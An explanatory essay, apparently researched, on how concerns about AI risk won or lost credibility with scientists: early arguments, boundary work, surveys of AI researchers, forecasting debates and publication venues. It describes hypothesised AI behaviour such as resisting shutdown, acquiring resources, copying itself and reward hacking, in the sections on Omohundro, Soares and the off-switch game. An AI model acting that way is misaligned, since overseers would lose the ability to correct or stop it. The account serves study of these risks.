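# How AI risk concerns gained or lost credibility with scientists outside the field

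## What was claimed, who had to be convinced, and how scientists grant credibility

The AI risk argument is the claim that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, or even human extinction, chiefly because people would lose control of it. A small community has made the argument since the 2000s, and a research field, AI safety, has developed around it. Scientists elsewhere were slow to take it seriously. In 2003 the British astronomer Martin Rees, who was himself warning about threats to civilisation, placed two early writers on runaway machine intelligence at the edge of the "visionary fringe" or beyond it, and compared belief in their predictions to belief in the Rapture, as Burden et al. (2023) recount in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. Twenty years later hundreds of scientists and public figures signed a statement that listed extinction from AI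 alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By then the argument had gained credibility, which here means other scientists' willingness to treat a claim as worth examining or acting on, whether or not it is true.

### The argument in outline

People may build machines that outperform them at most intellectual work, and nobody knows how to guarantee that such machines will pursue the goals their makers intended. If they pursue other goals, people may be unable to correct them or switch them off.

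The idea that machines could quickly surpass humans goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. He published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" in 1965 while he held research posts in Oxford, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that beat every human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. Its successors would be better designers still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, so long as it was "docile enough" to explain how to keep it under control.

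Much of the later reasoning about why a very intelligent machine might not be docile comes from Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford. His orthogonality thesis is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, where intelligence means only something like skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. If that is right, nobody can count on such a machine to work out for itself that it should be kind. Bostrom's best-known example is a machine that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and turns the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory. Limiting the order to a million does not obviously help, because the machine can never be quite certain that it has made a million, so it has a reason to keep recounting and to convert the planet into counting equipment.

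Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued that systems with very different goals would still tend to try to stay switched on, acquire resources and resist changes to their goals, because these are useful for almost any purpose. Nate Soares and colleagues showed that this makes an off switch harder to design than it sounds. If the designer gives shutdown too little value, the system has a reason to prevent it, and if the designer gives it too much, the system has a reason to cause it. Making the system indifferent to shutdown leaves it with a reason to take large gambles, because it loses nothing by being shut down when they fail.

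These arguments all concern an idealised agent that always maximises expected utility (the average value of an action's outcomes, weighted by their probability). Burden et al. point out that humans, the most general intelligence known, do not obviously behave like that. They also note that the definition of superintelligence makes the problem look hopeless, since a machine that can always outwit people can also outwit their precautions. For a long time, scientists who doubted these definitions had no experiment to run.

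Alan Turing published "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" in 1950, and Good's paper followed in 1965. Vernor Vinge's essay on the singularity, a point at which technology changes too fast to comprehend, appeared in 1993. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2012, the year deep learning, the method behind current AI systems, took off. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and published *Superintelligence* in 2014. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a technical research agenda, appeared in 2016, and the extinction statement followed in 2023. In July 2026, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposed a code of research conduct for the field.

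### Two audiences

Scientists outside AI safety are either mainstream AI researchers, who build the kind of system the argument is about, or scientists in other fields, such as physics, biology and economics. The two groups have different reasons for doubt.

The sociologist Robert Merton described a similar trade-off between insiders and outsiders in 1972, and *Insiders and Outsiders in Research on Machine Learning and Society* (Tao and Varshney, 2021) applies it to research on bias and fairness in AI. Insiders to a community have privileged access to knowledge about it, while outsiders may be less biased, and they question things that insiders take for granted. Merton was writing about social groups rather than professions, so the trade-off fits AI risk only loosely, but it is still recognisable.

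AI researchers can compare the argument with the systems they work on. For most of the period those systems were narrow, each good at the one task it was trained for, and working with them made talk of superintelligence less credible. It is unclear how much that experience should have counted, since the claim concerned machines that nobody had built. AI researchers also have a motive to dismiss the argument, because if it is right, success in their own field is dangerous and regulation may follow. Their objections could still be correct.

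A chemist has no such stake and no such knowledge, so the sensible response to a claim about what a future AI system would do is to find out what AI researchers think of it. Scientists in other fields therefore depend partly on the judgment of AI researchers. While most AI researchers were unconcerned, other scientists had a respectable reason to be unconcerned too.

### What non-specialists go by

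"Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, states the general problem in its title. Later philosophers have worked out criteria that a novice can apply without mastering the subject. In practice, scientists judging work outside their own field rely on a few proxies. Peer review indicates that specialists read the work and found no disqualifying fault. A doctorate or professorship means that other experts once examined the person, and a university or academy that lends its name to a claim risks its reputation if the claim proves foolish. A record of correct predictions also helps, where one exists. So does disinterestedness, which Merton considered one of the distinctive norms of science, because people discount a warning from someone who profits by it.

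Disputes over credibility also depend on what is being claimed. *Beyond regulatory compression*, a study of health research regulation, lists the usual tests: whether a finding contradicts current theory, whether others can replicate it, and whether the researcher has financial or political motives. Nearly all of these tests were hard to apply to the AI risk argument. It had no accepted theory of superintelligent machines to agree or conflict with, nobody can replicate an event that has not happened, and a forecast of extinction cannot build a track record in the ordinary way.

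The proxies are also less independent of one another than they look. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, tested whether peer reviewers respond to an author's name. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, a young, little-known researcher, wrote a finance paper together and submitted it to a journal. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name, some saw only Inoua's, and some saw no name (the design is described in the team's conference abstract, *Association Between Author Prominence and Peer Reviewers’ Willingness to Review*). Rejection was recommended by 23% of reviewers who saw Smith's name, 48% of those who saw no name, and 65% of those who saw Inoua's. Invited reviewers were also more likely to agree to read the paper when Smith's name was on it. The study used a single manuscript in a single field, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. But reviewers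 recommended rejecting the same text nearly three times as often under Inoua's name as under Smith's, which suggests that peer review judges a newcomer with an unfamiliar claim partly on credentials.

AI safety also had its own proxies for credibility. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* summarises a 2024 ethnography of the community by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed its online forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They found close-knit networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation. Reputation in the community may well track good judgement, but a physicist who has never read the forums cannot tell whether it does. The 2026 code would require researchers to document and share their work so that outsiders can check it.

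A more general objection to relying on proxies is that it already takes some expertise to tell a serious journal from a weak one, or a relevant credential from an irrelevant one. Scientists disagreed about whether a professorship in philosophy qualifies someone to speak about AI, and whether one in computer science qualifies someone to speak about human extinction, and no proxy could settle either question.

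### Boundary work

People can deny a claim credibility by saying that it is not science. Philosophers have long looked for a criterion to decide such cases, the most famous being Karl Popper's falsifiability. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) observed that people separate science from non-science every day without such a criterion. Journal editors reject manuscripts as unscientific, and funding agencies support physicists but not psychics. Gieryn used the term "boundary work" for scientists' practice of attributing selected characteristics to science to mark some other activity as non-science. He described three forms of it, each with its own purpose.

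In expulsion, one group keeps authority and resources for itself by shutting out rivals who also claim to be scientists. (Gieryn called this "monopolization" in 1983; Tao and Varshney are among those who call it expulsion.) Gieryn's example is phrenology, the practice of reading character from the bumps on a skull, in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh. The city's anatomists complained that phrenologists had religious and political ambitions, that their theories were too vague to test, and that they appealed to popular opinion instead of to experts. The philosopher William Hamilton challenged George Combe, the leading phrenologist, to name one practical anatomist who would stake his reputation on the doctrine. Combe replied that the experts had already made up their minds, and compared himself to Galileo. He failed to get the chair of logic at the university, and the British Association for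 the Advancement of Science would not let him form a phrenological section. Physiologists later took up some of the ideas of phrenology's founder, Franz Joseph Gall, but still excluded Combe.

Expansion extends scientific authority into areas that others control. John Tyndall, a professor at the Royal Institution in Victorian London, wanted public money and university places for science, and the Church and the engineers were both obstacles. He described science as practical and empirical when he argued against the clergy, and he backed a proposal, never carried out, to direct national prayer at one hospital and compare its death rates before and after. But when he argued against the engineers, he described science as theoretical and pure, a form of culture that needed no practical use to justify it.

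When scientists want to protect their autonomy, they define science so that blame falls outside it. In 1982 the Reagan administration wanted to restrict scientific communication because it feared that American research was strengthening the Soviet military. A National Academy of Sciences panel responded in a report that universities produce basic knowledge, that the leaks came mostly from equipment sales and espionage, and that university research should stay free of controls. But when the report discussed funding, the panel stressed how much military technology owes to basic research.

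Gieryn did not accuse any of these people of bad faith. Science is both pure and applied, and they chose the description that suited the occasion. Calling something boundary work also doesn't refute it. The anatomists who rejected phrenology had professional interests to defend, but they were also right. A field's boundaries also change over time. Grodal's 2018 study of nanotechnology, as summarised by Tao and Varshney, found that the field's early members first widened its definition to bring in newcomers, then narrowed it when the newcomers strained the field's identity and resources.

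### How new movements win acceptance

Boundary work describes the contest between a new group and the people already in place. In 2005, the sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross asked which newcomers tend to win that contest. They studied what they called scientific and intellectual movements, which are collective efforts to pursue a research programme "in the face of resistance" from other scholars. They borrowed their approach from research on political protest. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) sets out their four propositions and the reasoning behind each.

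A movement is more likely to emerge when people of high standing in a field object to its main tendencies. But the early champions of AI risk concerns were Yudkowsky, who worked outside the universities, and Bostrom, a philosopher, and neither had standing among AI researchers.

Success then depends on resources such as jobs, funding and prestige. AI safety did better on this count, at least later on. Burden et al. credit the publicity around *Superintelligence* and the rise of deep learning with attracting money and talent. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) also stresses the influence of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats reducing existential risk as a long-term moral priority.

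Movements also need places such as laboratories, conferences, retreats and university departments, where members can meet possible recruits over a long period. Online forums work less well because most of their readers are already interested.

The last condition is framing. Members have to present their ideas in a way that connects with what people in the field already care about. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is the obvious case. As *Mind the Gap!* describes it, the paper turned a philosophical worry into five technical problems:

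- negative side effects, or damage done on the way to a goal;
- reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted;
- scalable oversight, or supervising work that people cannot check item by item;
- safe exploration, or learning by trial without disastrous errors;
- robustness to distributional shift, or coping with conditions unlike those in training.

Recasting an AI risk argument means restating it as a technical problem that mainstream researchers recognise. An engineer could work on such a problem without holding a view about extinction.

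Frickel and Gross called their account a general theory, but *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* argues that this is too grand. They generalised from case studies and identified conditions that make success more likely, but didn't show how particular institutions and networks bring it about. The criticism seems fair, so the four propositions are more useful as a list of things to look for than as a way to predict outcomes.

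People in AI safety knew of this work. Muehlhauser (2014) interviewed Frickel for MIRI's website in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*. Frickel said the theory's most obvious users would be academics who want to change the direction of research in their field. He thought it was largely a mistake to believe that the best new ideas drive science. He said new ideas are necessary, but their champions also have to organise. His example was climate change, where deniers organised first and blocked policy even though the other side had better data.

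### Credibility and truth

If organisation can make a false claim credible, credibility alone is poor evidence of whether a claim is true. The dominant theory in nineteenth-century medicine was that cholera spread through noxious air, or miasma, and it was false. John Snow correctly argued that cholera spread through water, but the miasmatists dismissed him. His theory was eventually accepted, after the London outbreak of 1854. *Making sense of “alternative”, “complementary”, “unconventional” and “integrative” medicine* attributes many unnecessary deaths to the delay, because Snow's maps were already compelling evidence.

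The same article suggests that Snow would probably not have been taken seriously if he had not been a respected anaesthetist with Queen Victoria among his patients. His skill with anaesthetics had no bearing on how cholera spreads. The article offers no evidence that his reputation made the difference, but the guess is plausible given how far his methods and theory departed from the medicine of his day.

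## What surveys show about scientists' opinions, and how far they can be trusted

Scientists in other fields take their view of AI risk partly from AI researchers, whom several groups have surveyed since 2016. In the largest surveys, most respondents expected advanced AI to do more good than harm, and a majority also gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Most of the people invited never replied, so the respondents may not represent their field. Small changes to a question can also change the answers a lot.

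### The 2016 poll of AAAI Fellows

Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, thought Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had given the press a false idea of expert opinion. In March 2016 the AAAI, the main American learned society for AI, sent an anonymous poll on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, whom it honours for long and significant contributions to the field. The only question was when "we" would achieve superintelligence, and it quoted Bostrom's definition (an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field). According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 Fellows replied. None chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years, and 25% "never".

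Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, under a headline saying that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He reasoned that anything more than 25 years away is beyond the foreseeable horizon. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, and Etzioni's interpretation counted him among those who saw no danger. Bostrom had never argued that superintelligence was close, and he thought the dates in his own expert surveys were, if anything, too early. Dafoe and Russell added that, by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

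They also pointed out that Bostrom had asked the question Etzioni left out when he surveyed the 100 most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be either bad on balance or extremely bad for humanity.

Dafoe and Russell were right about the headline, since estimates of when superintelligence will arrive don't show what respondents expect to happen when it does. But the poll had some bearing on risk. The quarter who answered "never" had rejected a premise of the argument, and someone who expects superintelligence in a century can reasonably work on other things first. The figure from Bostrom's survey also needs care, because "bad on balance" covers outcomes much milder than extinction. In his response that November, Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous Fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, but he stood by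 his view that scientists should assess statements about AI risk with data.

His own data had another weakness, because most of the Fellows did not respond. Suppose a share *r* of the people invited to a survey answer it, and a share *p* of those who answer agree with some statement. The people known to agree then make up *rp* of everyone invited. The views of the remaining share, 1 − *r*, are unknown, so the true level of agreement could be anywhere from *rp*, if all of them disagree, to *rp* + 1 − *r*, if all of them agree.

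In Etzioni's poll, 80 of 193 Fellows replied, so *r* is about 0.41, and 92.5% of those who replied answered either "more than 25 years" or "never". The true share of Fellows who held that view could therefore be anywhere from 38% (0.41 × 0.925), if none of the others held it, to 97% (0.38 + 0.59), if all of them did. The poll alone does not establish that a majority held it. For "never" the range is 10% to 69%. These are worst cases, and it is very unlikely that all 113 Fellows who did not reply thought alike. But justifying a narrower range requires some reason to think that they resemble those who replied.

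### The AI Impacts surveys

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley led by Katja Grace, which polled researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covers the last two surveys and was published in a peer-reviewed AI journal in October 2025. In 2022 the group received replies from 738 researchers, 17% of those it contacted. In 2023 it wrote to researchers who had published in six venues instead of two, and 2,778 of the 18,459 with working email addresses replied, or 15%.

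Grace and colleagues defined "high-level machine intelligence" as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked respondents to assume that such machines will exist at some point, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023 the median respondent gave the worst outcome 5%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%. About 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave the worst outcome at least 5%.

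| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median probability of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Year by which high-level machine intelligence has a 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Respondents who wanted AI safety research to have higher priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The median estimate of the chance of disaster did not change in seven years. The share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in the 2022 survey to 38% in the 2023 survey, although ChatGPT and the well-known open letters about AI risk came out between the two. Support for safety research grew, but nearly all of the growth came before ChatGPT. So the 2023 letters can't have created the concern that these surveys measure, much of which already existed among researchers who had not signed anything.

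Researchers could give the argument some weight and still think poorly of the people who worried about it. In a 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues gave respondents a summary of Russell's version of the concern, that an advanced AI would follow its instructions literally even where people had meant something else. Of the respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Yet they did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems, and 55% attributed other people's worries largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

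With a response rate of 15%, the non-response formula implies that the share of all invited researchers who would have put at least 10% on an extremely bad outcome could be anything from 6% to 91%. To see how those who replied differed from those who did not, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and women 66% as common, while researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely as average to take part. Most of these traits had little to do with opinions about the outcome. On a separate question about extinction, academics and people in industry both gave a median of 5%. The team also paid participants $50 and described the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress, so that people would not choose to take part because of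 their views. Only 10% of respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which makes it unlikely that committed campaigners dominated the sample.

This is reasonable evidence that the true figure is nowhere near 6% or 91%, but researchers who find the whole subject silly may still have deleted the email. The invitations linked to the earlier surveys, which had been in the news, so recipients could find out what kind of questions to expect. Answers may also differ by seniority. Among all respondents, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 48% of those with 20 years or more in their current field. The funding is relevant to the test of disinterestedness, because it came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both major funders of AI safety. However, the anonymised data are public,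 so anyone can reanalyse them.

### What the wording does

Some AI researchers objected to the survey's questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, told Scientific American for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them came from the "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything, which not every AI researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it.

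The complaint about the assumption is only partly right. It applies to the question with five outcomes, but each respondent also received one of three questions that asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, without telling them to assume anything about future machines. Between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the version, gave at least 10%, compared with 38% for the question Dietterich criticised. AI Impacts responds in its *FAQ* that four wordings produced similar results in 2023, with a median of 5% on three of them and 10% on the other. Dietterich's other point is harder to answer. Both a 5% and a 1% chance of extinction are alarming, so a survey built this way has very few possible results that would reassure anybody.

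One group of respondents estimated the chance that AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment by any route, and their median answer was 5%. Another group estimated the chance that this happens specifically because people cannot control advanced AI systems, and their median was 10%. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more probable. Some of the difference may be chance, since different people answered the two questions and the shares giving at least 10% were close (47% in the first group and 51% in the second). If people tend to answer in round numbers, a small shift is enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. Naming a particular route to disaster may also make the disaster easier to imagine.

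The effects on forecasts of timing were much larger. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. The two events are nearly the same, but the aggregate forecast for a 50% chance was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Even among respondents asked about tasks, those who named a year for a given probability put the 50% chance 17 years away, while those who named a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

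The problem may be even worse for very small probabilities. In a 2023 study that Grace's team cites, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates in different ways how large the existential risk from AI is. Those who first saw example odds of other rare events gave estimates that were lower by a factor of nearly a million. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less easily swayed, but some of them may write 5% to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". If so, it is a mistake to multiply that figure by eight billion people as though it were a measured frequency.

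Who answers a survey matters as much as how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll of an audience at Harvard that used a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the AI researchers in the earlier survey. The organisers attribute the gap to several factors, including a self-selected audience, an added word in the question, the use of ranges instead of free answers, and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys.

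### Other groups and other questions

In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Thirty-six percent of respondents agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that 58% regarded artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, as a concern, and 57% thought it was on its way. Only 327 of the 6,323 researchers in the target population responded, so the share of that population who agreed about catastrophe could be anywhere from 2% to 97%, and we can learn almost nothing about the field as a whole from the 36% figure alone. The survey also didn't specify what probability counts as "plausibly". A researcher who puts the chance at 5% could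 honestly answer either way, so the 36% figure is compatible with the AI Impacts results but doesn't confirm them.

Michael's team also asked respondents to guess how their colleagues would answer, and on several questions the guesses were far from the actual results. For instance, respondents greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues believed that simply making models bigger would solve the field's practical problems. This matters for credibility because an outsider who asks an AI researcher what the field thinks will get such a guess. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, more than half of the respondents who were asked thought they disagreed at least moderately with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive.

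A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers a wider range of questions. Karanam, a member of the team, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the survey suggests they are not. Tech Brew (2025) quotes the team's complaint that the variety of researchers' views is "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people".

This result can be reconciled with AI Impacts, despite the apparent contradiction. The London team included an open question about the one thing that worried researchers most, and someone can put a 5% chance on extinction and still name misinformation or job losses. The AI Impacts respondents would probably have answered in much the same way. When they rated eleven scenarios in 2023, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while a catastrophe caused by a powerful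 AI with badly set goals came seventh. Whether researchers appear concerned about existential risk depends a good deal on whether they have to weigh it against other risks.

In March 2025, the AAAI published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About three-quarters thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Roughly 70% opposed pausing AGI research until such systems could be fully controlled, but 77% would rather design systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit than pursue AGI directly.

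More recent results appear more alarming. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, who answered in rounds and could revise their answers after seeing the group's. They gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. The study's examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A wave of cyberattacks could do $100 billion of damage without threatening human survival, so this finding isn't directly comparable to an estimate of extinction risk.

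*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% preferred faster progress. Opinion may well have shifted, given how much AI changed in those three years. But the size of any shift is unclear, because the later survey asked about slowing or stopping frontier development, while the earlier one asked about the preferred speed of AI as a whole, and different people may have answered.

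### Familiarity and concern

If many AI researchers are unworried about AI risk, it may be because they have never encountered the arguments for it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey designed to test this. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers. Of the 111 who responded, two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

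The mildest statement, that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, had the agreement of 77% of respondents. But 43% thought that such risks are generally overstated. The two figures add up to 120%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both. These views are consistent, because a person can think that a problem deserves professional attention and that its most vocal advocates exaggerate it.

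Field then compared respondents' opinions with their knowledge of AI safety research. Omohundro's argument about self-preservation and resources is known in that research as instrumental convergence. Only 21% of respondents knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Those who knew it better were less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated. The pattern was similar for scalable oversight, one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Among respondents familiar with it, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

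The data fit other explanations equally well. People who already worry about AI have a reason to read about AI safety, and so to learn its vocabulary. A taste for abstract argument could also lead people both to read about AI safety and to worry about AI. Grace and colleagues found the same association in 2023, with a median extinction estimate of 9% among those who had thought a lot about the question and 5% among those who had thought little. In discussing a related result, they warned that people may think about the subject because it worries them.

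Field's sample may also have affected the result. Most of his safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the survey, and they know the terms and hold the concerns as part of their job. Even ten such people in a sample of 111 could account for some of the correlation. The correlation was not strong anyway. For instrumental convergence the coefficient was −0.23, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation in opinion. Knowing a term is also an imperfect sign of having considered the idea. About half of the respondents agreed that advanced AI systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, which is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts, and many of them must have reached that view without knowing the term.

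Field also ran a small experiment, which can test for cause and effect in a way that a correlation can't. He randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts, then asked for their opinions again. One group read Russell on the difficulty of controlling AI, another read a classic warning about dangerous technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a third read a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth read a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey. Reading for under five minutes is also a weak intervention. Still, if ignorance were the main obstacle, one might have expected a clear explanation from a leading AI researcher to have a slightly larger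 effect.

### Long arguments that changed few minds

In 2022, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity that rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. It brought together specialists in several kinds of risk and 88 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. Grace and colleagues report that the median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The AI experts gave 3%, experts on nuclear and biological risks gave 2%, and general specialists in existential risk gave 4.75%. The groups debated for months and ended up roughly as far apart as they had begun.

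The nuclear and biological experts' answers are notable because few surveys cover scientists outside AI. Their median was much closer to the AI experts' median than to the superforecasters'. However, the sample was small, and people who study catastrophes professionally are not typical of physicists or biologists.

The institute then tried a more structured debate, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), with 22 people from the two ends of the range. The concerned group, all specialists in the subject, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for the questions on which they differed, especially those that events would settle by 2030. Neither group moved substantially towards the other, and the organisers found little sign that either had misunderstood the other's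 case. This counts against the idea that unfamiliarity explains most scepticism, since these sceptics knew the arguments well by the end. It counts equally against the sceptics' hope that concerned people would worry less once they had heard the objections.

One of the best test questions the participants found was whether, before 2030, independent evaluators would report that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They estimated that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the sceptics and the concerned group. Much of the disagreement was about how soon the danger would arrive, and the two groups were much closer when they considered the next thousand years instead of the present century. Over that span, the sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would severely harm humanity, for example by causing extinction,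 a major fall in population or very low well-being.

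## Publication venue: from online forums to scientific journals

Few scientists will study the case for AI risk as closely as the sceptics in that debate did. Most decide whether the subject deserves an hour of their time based on much less, and one of the first things they notice is where a paper was published.

A good journal saves scientists outside the field a lot of work. Its editors reject most submissions, so there is less to read. Specialists criticise the rest, and they can be blunt because authors usually don't learn their names. The final version is permanent, so other researchers can cite and build on it. A hiring committee with forty applicants can count each one's publications in good venues without reading them. Outsiders get none of this help with an essay on a website, even one that is better reasoned than the average journal article.

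A venue's standing also depends on the reader's field. In machine learning, the most prestigious venues are conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which review full papers and reject most of them. Many other sciences give conference papers little weight. A NeurIPS paper can therefore impress AI researchers and mean nothing to a biologist, while both know how hard it is to publish in *Nature*.

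### From essays to a university press

In the 2000s most writing on AI risk appeared outside academia. Yudkowsky published essays and long reports through his own institute, and in 2009 he founded LessWrong, an online forum about rationality that later became a main meeting place for AI safety researchers. A few pieces reached academic venues. Bostrom described an AI whose goal is to make paperclips in a 2003 philosophy paper. In 2008 Omohundro presented his argument that AI systems would tend to preserve themselves at a small conference on artificial general intelligence. That same year Oxford University Press published a chapter by Yudkowsky in a book on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited. None of these pieces went through peer review at a leading AI conference.

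Oxford University Press also published *Superintelligence*, in 2014. University presses ask academics to assess manuscripts, so the book's argument now had the backing of a highly respected publisher. Many AI researchers still dismissed the book as philosophy. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, said in 2015 that he didn't worry about AI turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, the Montreal AI professor David Krueger recalls that until quite recently most academics wrote off the AI safety community as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compares their reaction to the suspicion people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

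It was fair to call Bostrom's book "philosophy", but this was a weak objection. Any argument about machines that don't exist yet has to be partly conceptual, and a reader who thinks the orthogonality thesis is false can say where the reasoning goes wrong. The objection had some merit, though, because Bostrom offered no theorem or experiment that an AI researcher could check, and he had never built a learning system. The publisher's reputation was evidence that the book was serious scholarship, but not that real AI systems would ever resemble Bostrom's idealised agent, which AI researchers doubted.

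### Into the machine-learning conferences

Soares and colleagues presented their work on shutdown at a workshop at AAAI's annual conference in 2015. The following year, a leading machine-learning conference hosted its first workshop on AI safety, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out as a preprint, a paper posted publicly before or without peer review.

Papers on AI risk then appeared at the main conferences. "The Off-Switch Game" (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, modeled the shutdown problem mathematically. A robot is considering an action whose value to a person is *U*, but it doesn't know *U*. It can act, which is worth E[*U*] on average, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or wait and let the person decide. If the person stops the action exactly when *U* is negative, waiting is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], which is never less than E[*U*] or 0. So a robot that is unsure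 what people want has a reason to leave its off switch alone. The result depends on the person judging correctly, and the advantage of waiting disappears if the robot is certain about *U*. Reviewers who had no opinion about superintelligence could check the proof and argue about its assumptions. In 2021 NeurIPS accepted a paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues that proved a version of Omohundro's claim for a class of simple decision problems.

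*AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) still described AI safety as a nascent research community. The community had regular workshops at NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI but no independent conference. Workshops usually review papers lightly, and a workshop paper adds little to a CV.

Many of the field's best-known papers circulated only as preprints, which was normal in machine learning. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before it starts. AI researchers therefore don't think less of a paper for being a preprint, but scientists from fields that publish more slowly may well do so.

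### What took the place of journals

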